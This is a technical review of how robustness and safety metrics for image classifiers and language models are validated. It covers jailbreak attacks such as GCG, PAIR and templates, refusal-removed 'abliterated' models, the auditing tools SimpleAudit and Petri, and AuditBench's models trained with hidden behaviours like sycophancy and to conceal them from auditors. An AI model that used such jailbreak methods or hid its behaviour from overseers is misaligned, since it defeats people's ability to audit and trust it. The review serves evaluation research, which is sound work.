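Kim and colleagues first used the granulated coefficient, which compares networks that differ in a single setting. The results varied so much from group to group that they considered it unreliable here. Some of this variation is unavoidable because the number of attack steps has only two values, so each group that varies this setting contains two networks and has a τ of either 1 or −1. If the average τ over many such groups is close to zero, the standard deviation must be close to 1.

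Their alternative pools all the networks that share a value of one setting. For architecture, they compute τ among the ResNet-18 networks, then among each kind of WideResNet, and average the three results. This shows whether a measure works within one architecture or training method. But the other seven settings all vary together, so this method does not remove the confounding that the granulated coefficient was designed to remove.

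Some measures correlate better with the gap within a single architecture. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which measures the total size of the weights, has a τ of 0.18 over all networks and 0.37 within an architecture. The logarithm of this product is roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10, so in a mixed set it mainly reflects differences in architecture.

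Boundary thickness measures the length of the stretch between an image and its attacked version where the network remains undecided. Its τ with the gap is −0.02 over all networks, but among networks with plain adversarial training, thicker boundaries go with clearly smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues point out that the paper proposing the measure tested it only on networks trained that way. The paper's result was correct for those networks but did not extend to networks trained with TRADES or MART.

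Another measure is 1/σ, where σ is the largest amount of random noise that one can add to the weights before the error on attacked images rises by 10 percentage points. Its τ with test robust accuracy is 0.61, among the highest in the study. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks trained with the same number of attack steps, the average τ fell to 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.54 between groups.

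By the measure's definition, a network that already fails on every attacked image scores close to zero, because noise cannot make it 10 points worse and so σ can be very large. Kim and colleagues found scores below 5 for the non-robust networks and above 5 for the robust ones. The measure therefore separates the two groups well, but the pooled correlation makes it look as if it could also rank the networks within each group.

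The inverse margin on attacked images was the most stable measure for robust accuracy, with a τ of 0.61 over all networks and an average between 0.52 and 0.64 whichever setting was fixed. It is 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10% of the attacked training images fall below. A high inverse margin went with robustness, the opposite of what one would expect, probably because γ is often negative on attacked images and squaring removes the sign. A fragile network that is confidently wrong has a γ near −1 and scores about 1, while a robust network with a γ of −0.2 scores 25. The measure would fail for a network robust enough to have a large positive γ, since a γ of 0.9 also gives a score close to 1.

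Robust accuracy was difficult to predict among the more robust networks, those with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. Kim and colleagues combined that loss with one other measure at a time in a linear formula. The formulas explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the gap but only 4% to 48% of the variance in test robust accuracy, which is the relevant quantity for someone choosing between two adversarially trained networks.

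### How far to trust the PGD reference

The 1,344 networks cover many levels of robustness, reached in many ways, although all the adversarial training used the same budget. The reference measure of robustness, ten-step PGD, is a weaker part of the study. It can expose a network that has collapsed after single-step training, but it can misrank training methods, as it did with MART in the MAIR results. A third of the adversarially trained networks in this study were trained with MART, so some of the measured differences between methods may be in the wrong direction.

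Kim and colleagues chose PGD because AutoAttack took ten minutes per batch on their larger WideResNet, and they estimated that attacking all the networks with it would take at least a year on six GPUs. They computed the gap with both methods for 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and the results lay almost on a straight line, with two exceptions. This suggests that PGD is adequate for measuring the gap in published models, but the comparison did not include the networks they trained themselves.

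A practical compromise would have been to run AutoAttack on a sample of 100 networks, chosen to cover the training methods and the range of PGD results, using 1,000 test images for each. This would have shown whether the ranking of the measures changed.

The measures were also tested on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Margins, average losses and the size of the input gradient correlated with the gap on all three datasets, with a τ of at least 0.25 in absolute value. Most of these models were trained in similar ways, so the comparison adds new datasets and some new architectures but few new levels of robustness. Architecture again affected the correlations. For CIFAR-100, the path norm had a τ of 0.09 over all models and 0.55 among models with the same architecture.

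### Class separation: ROBY and RDI

Another family of metrics measures how well a network separates the classes internally. A classifier's later layers turn each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. If the vectors of each class form a tight cluster far from the other clusters, an image might have to change more before the network assigns it to another class. An evaluator can measure this separation on unaltered images, without running an attack or computing gradients.

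In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed a metric that combines the spread within each class with the distance between classes. Lower values are meant to indicate more robust networks. They used standard training for ten architectures on each of three datasets and compared ROBY with the success rate of PGD attacks. The ordinary correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

ROBY puts the ten networks in exactly the same order as PGD for all three datasets and both attack norms, which is closer agreement than the PGD results can support. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks have ℓ∞ attack success rates of 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each rate is about 0.5 percentage points, so the order of these three is largely a matter of chance. Even a metric that measured true robustness perfectly would often order them differently from PGD.

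The attack settings that Chen and colleagues give for CIFAR-10, a budget of 1.0 and a step size of 2, are also ambiguous. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this budget allows any image, and a working attack should succeed almost every time, but the reported ℓ∞ success rates are between 39% and 89%. If the values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, an eighth of the usual one. Standard networks can differ at such a small budget, but the correlation would then be weak evidence about larger attacks.

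Chen and colleagues also computed ROBY after adversarial training. The score on unaltered images improved for 29 of the 30 networks, but usually only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the average improvement was 0.02, while the standard networks differed from each other by up to 0.42. An adversarially trained SqueezeNet scores 0.60 and a standard ResNet-101 scores 0.21, which makes the standard network look far more robust. This order is probably wrong, given what adversarial training does to other networks at the usual budgets, but the comparison includes no attack results for the adversarially trained networks to check it against.

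Five years later, Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, tested ROBY again and found clear outliers on every dataset. They trace the problem to ROBY's normalisation, which rescales distances separately for each network, so that scores from different networks are not comparable. Their own metric, the Robustness Difference Index, avoids this step:

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{D_{\mathrm{between}}-D_{\mathrm{within}}}{\max\left(D_{\mathrm{between}},D_{\mathrm{within}}\right)}.$$

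D_within is the average distance from a feature vector to the centre of its class, and D_between is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If these are 3 and 6, RDI is 0.5. Multiplying all the features by ten changes neither the ratio of these distances nor RDI. Computing RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

Song and colleagues compared six standard architectures on four image datasets and seven on a fifth. On each dataset, RDI rose with average accuracy under four attacks. It also rose for a set of speech-recognition models.

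On CIFAR-10, however, the attacks were probably too weak for this purpose. The budget was 0.1, more than three times the 8/255 at which standard networks have almost no robust accuracy, so a strong attack should leave almost no robust accuracy to compare. But the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a colour value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. Networks that did better under this attack may have been harder to attack in ten small steps without being more robust. Averaging over four attacks makes the problem worse, because one successful attack is enough to show that a network is not robust on an image.

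Song and colleagues also compared standard networks with adversarially trained copies and found that almost all the copies had a higher RDI. Because the comparison has only two groups, the higher RDI could come from any of the other changes that adversarial training causes. Neither experiment deliberately created intermediate levels of robustness.

RDI also has a limit that no choice of models can remove, because it depends only on the features of unaltered test images. Two networks that produce the same features for these images get the same RDI, even if one of them misclassifies very slightly altered versions of every image. ROBY has the same limit when computed on unaltered images. Such metrics can work only if the training methods in use happen to make class separation and robustness rise together. The five-level CIFAR-10 series would be a way to check whether they do.

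### The studies side by side

| Study | Models | Source of variation | Reference measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 100 | Architecture; retraining on attacked images | CLEVER and a global Lipschitz constant | Neuron coverage: τ of −0.16 to −0.29 with CLEVER |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 on each of three datasets | Architecture | Success rate of PGD | ROBY: correlations of 0.89 to 0.98, with outliers in a later test |
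| Stutz and colleagues | More than 70 | Training method and its settings | Loss under 20-step PGD; AutoAttack error | Average-case flatness: 0.87 with loss, 0.72 with robust accuracy for 19 methods |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Retrained versions of one detector | Retraining with or without a coverage requirement | Detection accuracy on altered images | No evidence that coverage helps |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,344, plus more than 100 public models | Eight training settings | 10-step PGD | Margin on attacked images: τ of 0.79 with the gap, 0.60 with robust accuracy |
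| Song and colleagues | 6 or 7 on each of five image datasets | Architecture; standard or adversarial training | Average accuracy under four attacks | RDI rises with accuracy under attack, but the CIFAR-10 attacks look weak |

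## Language models of different robustness, and the metrics tested on them

Developers can set an image classifier's level of robustness through the training budget ε. Text has no such setting, so researchers have varied the robustness of language models by adding rounds of adversarial training, saving a model at different stages of training, or changing its training data. Most of these researchers wanted to explain robustness, not to test metrics. The existing tests of metrics use fewer levels of robustness than the better studies of image classifiers.

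### Rounds of adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of them into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so no judge is needed. They calculated the attack success rate only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

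Without adversarial training, the larger models were not reliably more robust. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a short string that changes the model's answer when added to the end of the text. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference to robustness. Choosing models of different sizes, even from one family, therefore does not reliably produce a set graded by robustness.

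Adversarial training changed robustness much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the ordinary training data, and saved a copy of it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because the compute per round grows roughly in proportion to model size.

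Unlike adversarially trained image classifiers, the saved copies usually kept or improved their accuracy on unaltered text during training, so a fall in clean accuracy can't explain why a metric ranks them correctly. Training time could explain it, because it rises with every round. An evaluator could check this by training another copy for the same number of rounds on unattacked text. All the copies from one run share most of their training history, so a correlation across them counts as one observation, as does a correlation across the settings of an adjustable image classifier.

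The copies' robustness also depends on the type of attack. Training against GCG protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the adversarial string came slightly earlier in the text, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. The copy that is most robust to one kind of attack may therefore be nearly as fragile as the other copies under a different kind.

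An attack's success rate also depends on how much compute it uses. For Pythia on spam, attacking one text with a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, but spending more compute on it raised the success rate again. At every model size, an attacker could hold the success rate at 2% by increasing compute more slowly than the developer increased adversarial training.

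### Stages of post-training

Chatbot developers start with a base model that predicts text, then post-train it in several stages. For the Tulu 3 models, the first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The second was preference optimisation, in which it learns which of two answers is better. The third was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model is available from each stage.

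Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much compute it takes to break each copy. Let R(λ) be the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within λ attempts, and let C(λ) be the average compute used per request up to that point. The compute to reach 50% risk is

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\right\}.$$

Suppose each attempt takes 10 units of compute, and an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests at the first attempt and on another 25 at the second. Only the other 70 requests need a second attempt, so the average compute per request after two attempts is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 units. Risk is then 55%, so C₀.₅ is 17. A model that never reaches 50% risk within the allowed attempts has an infinite C₀.₅.

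Besides GCG, the study used PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, and JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates. The table gives C₀.₅ in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), followed by the attack success rate after ten attempts.

| Copy of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached; 31% | not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
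| After preference optimisation | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning and became easier to break with each later stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation overfitted the model to data with few attacks, and that the rewards in the last stage did little to reinforce refusals, but they did not test these explanations.

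This set is useful for testing metrics because the four copies share an architecture and all three attacks rank them in the same order. Robustness rises and then falls, so a metric that only tracks the amount of post-training would rank the last copy first instead of third. A score unrelated to robustness has a 1 in 24 chance of ordering the four correctly. However, the last two copies are too close to separate under GCG, where the uncertainties are about 27 and 14 TFLOPs. The study's ten seeds varied the attacks and not the training, so the results don't establish whether another training run would give the same order.

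Compute to 50% risk (C₀.₅) is harder to interpret when models differ in size. Under GCG, it rose from 20 TFLOPs for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to about 400 for the one with 7 billion. But the larger model is about 15 times as big and takes about 15 times as much compute per pass, so the number of passes needed rose by only about a third. A metric that measured only the number of parameters would correlate well with C₀.₅, so an evaluator should also look at the number of attempts.

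Several totals in the table may also leave out the compute used by the judge. By the paper's formula, one call to the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads at least 1,800 tokens, takes about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than those totals. Leaving it out probably wouldn't affect the order of the Tulu copies, which are all the same size, but it could change the ratios between models.

Reinforcement learning aimed specifically at safety gave mixed results. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received such training:

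| Attack | Success against Qwen3-4B | Success against the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The safety-trained version was harder to break with ordinary language but easier to break with GCG's meaningless strings. The researchers point out that its training used only natural-language attacks. That could explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. For testing metrics, the pair is like an image classifier trained against attacks bounded in one norm and tested with attacks bounded in another. A metric should rank the two models differently depending on which attack it is meant to predict.

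### Changing the training data

Developers can filter text about dangerous topics out of the pretraining data. Refusal training added later leaves the knowledge in place, so someone with access to the weights may be able to recover it with a little fine-tuning. If the model never learned it, the fine-tuning has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text about biological threats, and the filtered models withstood harmful fine-tuning for much longer than models whose safeguards came from post-training.

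Filtering changes a model's tamper resistance, which is its robustness to an attacker who can alter the weights. A suitable reference measurement would be how much harmful fine-tuning a model withstands before its dangerous knowledge passes a chosen level. Refusal rates would be a poor substitute, because filtered and unfiltered models may refuse equally often before anyone tampers with them.

Harmless fine-tuning can lower robustness as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two collections of everyday questions and answers, none about safety. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and measured the share it fulfilled. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more than the model it came from, and the share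 rose further or stayed at its higher level with more epochs.

They then fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This raised the harm score far less than fine-tuning on the human-written answers did. The fine-tuning procedure was the same, so the content of the human-written answers must have caused most of the damage. An evaluator could use the self-trained copies to check that a metric does not simply detect that a model has been fine-tuned.

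The effect of adding safety examples depends on what the examples teach, even though adding them looks like the most direct way to set a model's level of robustness. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn had a language model revise answers to follow one of three written sets of principles, then trained other models on the revisions. The first set called for a generally helpful and harmless assistant. The second drew on Aristotle's ethics and encouraged independence and self-respect as well as honesty and justice. The third required the assistant to accept human authority.

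One experiment trained a Mistral model that had already learned the general principles on increasing numbers of new examples. The tests were HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and a measure of whether the model endorsed statements that would be worrying from a much more capable system, such as wanting more power or less human oversight. More examples of the general kind had no significant effect on the endorsements. Examples based on Aristotle's ethics increased them, while the obedience examples reduced them. On HarmBench, the obedience examples made the model less safe, and those based on Aristotle's ethics kept it as safe or made it slightly safer.

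The same increase in dose therefore produced a flat trend, a rise or a fall, depending on the examples and the test. An evaluator who assigned safety levels by counting examples could get several models at the same level, or levels in reverse order. The obedience series is still useful for testing metrics because it separates two things that people call safety. A metric of resistance to misuse should fall along the series, while a metric of willingness to accept oversight should rise.

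### SimpleAudit and models with refusals removed

A buyer may need to compare models for a language or sector that has no safety benchmark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose, SimpleAudit, and tests its scores on models that differ in safety. The paper's example is a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot that it could run on its own computers.

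SimpleAudit uses three language models. The auditor plays a user and questions the target, which is the model under test, over several turns. The judge then reads the conversation and gives it a severity s from 0, the worst failure, to 4. For N scenarios, the score is

$$\text{Score}=\frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

For example, severities of 4, 4, 3 and 0 give a score of 100 × 11/16, or about 69. The complete failure in the fourth scenario isn't visible in this average, so SimpleAudit separately reports the critical rate, which is the share of scenarios with a severity of 0 (25% in this example).

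In their main test, Gautam and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters as targets. They tested each model in its normal form and in an "abliterated" version, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. The two versions were meant to differ in safety but not in capability. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, ten times for each combination of target, auditor and judge.

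They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the normal model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means no overlap. Ten runs of each version form 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that the normal model scored higher in 98 of them, counting a tie as half. The results for the larger auditors and judges were:

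| Target size | Judge 35B, auditor 35B | Judge 35B, auditor 122B | Judge 122B, auditor 35B | Judge 122B, auditor 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 9B | 0.995 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 35B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The lowest value, 0.890, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1. All the other values are above 0.9, so the tool clearly distinguishes the two versions.

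However, the 20 runs behind each value come from only two models, which may also differ in ways unrelated to safety. To test whether the score measures safety, the study has three pairs of models, all from one family. If the score reflected a stable trait unrelated to safety, it would still favour the normal version in all three pairs with a probability of 1 in 8. Such a coincidence is less likely here because the judge reads the conversations and rates their safety.

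### How much of the score comes from the target

A score could also depend more on the auditor or the judge than on the target. To check this, Gautam and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores with the three roles as factors. For each factor they calculated a partial η², which compares the variation due to that factor (SS, a sum of squares) with the variation that no factor explains:

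$$\eta^2_{\text{partial}}=\frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}}+SS_{\text{residual}}}.$$

Partial η² was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of the total variance. If the contributions simply add together, the target accounts for about 38% of the total variance, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with 36% unexplained. Among the normal models alone, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, so the score also picks up differences between targets other than the removal of refusals.

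The third check was whether the scores stabilize when the audit is repeated. For normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. The paper concludes that ten runs make scores stable to within about a point.

That is too optimistic, because the nine runs are all among the same ten. If single runs vary as much as the 8.3 implies, their standard deviation is about 11 points, and the average of any nine would typically be within 0.9 points of the ten-run average simply because the two averages share nine runs. The average of ten new runs would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

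### Separation without an order

Gautam and colleagues claim that their score has what they call instrumental validity, meaning that it responds to a known difference in safety, depends mainly on the target and is repeatable. They do not claim that it measures real-world safety in Norwegian public services, which local experts would have to judge. They also say that a good score does not certify a model, prove legal compliance or cover every hazard, and that changing the auditor, judge or scenarios creates a new instrument.

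Even within these limits, the test compares only two groups, so it is better evidence that a metric separates them than that it ranks models correctly by robustness. A metric that gave 90 to every model that ever refused a harmful request and 10 to every model that never did would pass, even though it would give the same score to a model that refuses one request in ten and a model that refuses nine in ten. The Tulu copies could provide intermediate levels, since their attack success rates under PAIR are 42%, 75%, 79% and 100%.

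In practice, buyers want to compare models that all have some safety training. The paper's case study compares Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scores 43.7 and Gemma 37.6. The standard deviations between runs are about 5 points, so with ten runs each, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 and probably isn't just noise between runs. It is less certain that the gap reflects a difference in safety, because there was no reference measurement for these models and the earlier test compared models that differed in another way.

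The ranking of the models can also change with the type of failure. Borealis had a lower overall critical rate than Gemma at every size, but a higher rate in the language scenarios at three of the four sizes. Gautam and colleagues therefore advise against reducing the results to a single ranking.

### The same checks applied to Petri

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, also has an auditor model question a target, but its judge rates 38 dimensions of behaviour because the tool is meant to help researchers discover problems. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the same scenarios and models to see whether any dimension would pass their checks.

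The dimension "concerning" passed. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every combination of target size, auditor and judge in the table above, and the target had a larger effect than the auditor or the judge. Two other dimensions failed for different reasons:

- "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended strongly on the target, with a partial η² of about 0.5 and hardly any effect from the auditor or judge. But its AUROC was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes, so it did not reliably separate normal from abliterated models. It seemed to reflect capability, as smaller models behaved more strangely.
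- "Admirable" responded to the removal of refusals, but the judge affected it at least as much as the target did. The partial η² was 0.26 for the judge and 0.20 for the target.

The 0.52 for SimpleAudit would not be enough by itself to show that the score measures safety. As the first failure shows, a score can depend mostly on the target and still measure something else.

Of the 38 dimensions, 13 never registered anything in the main comparison and eight registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations. Another three registered more often but barely responded to either safety or model size, which left 14. Requiring only one of the 14 to succeed is a lenient test. If each dimension had a stable but random direction in each of the three pairs of models, one or two of the 14 would separate all three pairs in the expected direction by chance. "Concerning" is unlikely to have passed by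 chance, since removing refusals changed it by more than 3.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. But anyone who picks a dimension because it passed should test it again on other models.

Gautam and colleagues propose comparing the scores with human judgement and running the same checks on deliberately bad scoring tools. Testing bad tools would show whether the checks can reject a tool as a whole, which the tests on SimpleAudit and Petri could not show.

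### What refusal rates miss

Evaluators often record a single answer to each harmful request, usually the model's most likely one. Models that refuse every request all get an attack success rate of 0%, even though some may be much closer to complying than others.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, directly estimated the probability of a harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Starting from the request, they followed at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 2⁸ = 256 openings. A judge model labelled each opening as harmful or safe, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They call this sum harmful reachability.

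They tested four models on 100 requests, first as written and then with 18 jailbreak templates. For the templates, the table gives the share of requests on which any template succeeded at least once, and the highest reachability any template produced on each request, averaged over the requests.

| Model | Success, no attack | Reachability, no attack | Success, templates | Reachability, templates |
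|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

For a request with a reachability of 0.211, ten independently sampled answers would include a harmful one about 91% of the time (1 − 0.789¹⁰), compared with 2% for a reachability of 0.002. A user who presses "try again" might therefore get a harmful answer from Mistral without any jailbreak.

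Mistral has by far the highest reachability for plain requests, but the two Qwen models overtake it when the attack templates are added. Reachability without an attack would therefore be a misleading guide to which of these models is easiest to jailbreak.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the measure by sampling 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and having a different judge label them. Prompts with higher reachability produced harmful answers more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these correlations are across prompts within one model, they support using reachability to decide which prompts to investigate, but not yet to rank models. Supporting that second use would require testing many more than four models.

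The measure also uses openings of only eight tokens, which is a few words, so an answer that starts helpfully and then refuses may count as harmful, while one that starts with a warning and then complies may count as safe. Another limit is that Qwen2.5-7B, which labelled the openings, was also one of the four models under test.

### Judges, seeds and attack budgets

Measurement noise can hide differences between levels of robustness. Gautam and colleagues had judge models of several sizes rate the same conversations and compared their ratings with GPT-5's. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had called serious as minor or as passes. The judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated the conversations again.

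A judge that is equally strict with every model has little effect on the differences between their scores, but changing the auditor can alter those differences. With GPT-5 as the auditor, SimpleAudit's scores for the normal models all dropped into a narrow range, so the tool could no longer tell them apart. An auditor that is too weak causes the opposite problem by putting too little pressure on every model.

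Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* why a stronger attack is not always a better test. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If a stronger attack still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. An evaluator testing a graded set of models should use several attack budgets, so that each pair of neighbouring robustness levels is separated by at least one of them.

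Measuring rare failures also requires many prompts. By Kaur's formula, a test that finds no harmful answers needs 458 prompts to increase the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate tenfold. The same increase for 0.05% over 0.1% needs about 4,600. The formula assumes independent prompts, so a test with many similar prompts needs more.

The training seed can matter as much as the intended level of robustness. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, five Llama models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. All five received the same 440 requests, so the spread came from the training seeds and from randomness in the answers. A single fine-tuned model's score also varied across five tests, generally more than the original model's did. Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness in the answers, but it may also hide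 the harmful answers that Kapoor and colleagues measured.

A range of 9 points among five models suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two levels 80% of the time takes about ten training runs per level, and detecting a 10-point difference takes three or four. Variation is usually smaller than in this extreme case.

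## Whether findings carry over to other models

The training methods that produce the different levels of robustness in a graded set also change the models in other ways. For example, they may shrink the weights or make the models less confident. A metric that responds to one of these side effects can rank the models in the set correctly and still fail on models that became robust in another way.

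### Right within each method, wrong across methods

Suppose a metric's score is a tenth of a model's robust accuracy in per cent. Models trained with method A get 4 extra points because the method leaves a trace that the metric picks up. Method B leaves no such trace.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 6.0 |
| A2 | 30% | 7.0 |
| A3 | 40% | 8.0 |
| B1 | 35% | 3.5 |
| B2 | 45% | 4.5 |
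| B3 | 55% | 5.5 |

Within each method, the rank correlation between score and robust accuracy is 1, but across all six models it is −0.26 (the squared rank differences sum to 44). A1, the least robust model, scores higher than B3, the most robust.

An evaluator who trained models only with method A would call this metric perfect, no matter how many levels and seeds the set had. An evaluator who used both methods would reach the same conclusion if they computed the correlation separately for each method and averaged the results. Someone who knew about the 4 extra points could subtract them, but could not correct for a third method whose effect on the score nobody had measured.

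Martin and Mahoney (2021) found a reversal of this kind in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, although they studied test accuracy instead of robustness and their groups differed in depth instead of training method. One of their metrics, Alpha, needs only a network's weights. For each layer, it measures how quickly the large eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the weights become rarer with size, and then it averages the results over the layers. In each group of equally deep networks trained on SVHN, Alpha fell as test accuracy rose, as the theory behind it predicts. When Martin and Mahoney pooled all 54 networks, Alpha rose with test accuracy, an example of Simpson's paradox. This reversal did not occur for Alpha among the 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator with only those networks would have missed it.

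A metric can rank models perfectly by robustness under one training method and still fail on models produced another way. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose training rule picks the shortest weight vector w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training point x with label y = ±1. The distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point is then 1/‖w‖. If two SVMs have weight vectors of length 0.5 and 2, their nearest points are at distances 2 and 0.5, so the one with the shorter vector is more robust. Length is informative here only because the SVM training rule determines it. Multiplying the first classifier's weights by 8 leaves its decisions and distances unchanged but gives its weight vector a length of 4, so a metric based on length would wrongly rank it as less robust than the second.

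### Holding out a training method

To check for such traces, an evaluator can choose and tune a metric on models from some training methods, freeze it, and then apply it to models from a method not used in the tuning. The evaluator should check how the metric ranks these held-out models against the models used for tuning, as well as against each other. In the example above, a metric tuned on A would rank the three B models perfectly, but it orders only one of the nine pairs of one A model and one B model correctly. The evaluator should also repeat the test with each method held out in turn.

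The number of training methods matters more here than the number of models. A metric that fails on a third of all training methods has about a 20% chance, (2/3)⁴, of passing on all four held-out methods, even with hundreds of models per method.

Averaging over the held-out methods can also hide a failure, so the worst-case criterion of Dziugaite and colleagues is useful here too. For a measure φ and a family F of environments, meaning experimental settings, it is

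$$\sup_{e\in F}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim P^e}\left[\ell(\phi,\omega)\right].$$

In their study, ω is a pair of training runs from environment e, and the loss ℓ counts how often the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. The results depended on which setting changed. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth.

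For a safety metric, each environment could be a training method. The evaluator would have to state which methods the family includes, since no metric can be expected to work for every possible method. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about theories of generalisation.

None of the studies of graded image classifiers ran this test in full. Kim and colleagues came closest. They reported results for each training method and ran a check on public RobustBench models, but most of those models had adversarial training too. They found that boundary thickness was informative for plain adversarial training but not for TRADES or MART, which shows why the test is needed.

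### AuditBench

The most complete test across training methods for language models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tests tools that look for hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of concealment training. The behaviours include flattering every user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, others from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which gives a model answers to avoid as well as answers to copy. KTO made the models less likely to confess.

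An AI agent then investigated each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. In the default configuration the agent could only chat with the model, and in 12 others it also had an auditing tool. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its investigations of models with document training and SFT, but only 22.2% of those with conversation training and KTO. White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, helped only on the easiest group of models. The table shows how the agent's average success rate with five such tools differed from its success rate without them.

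| Source of the behaviour | SFT concealment | KTO concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

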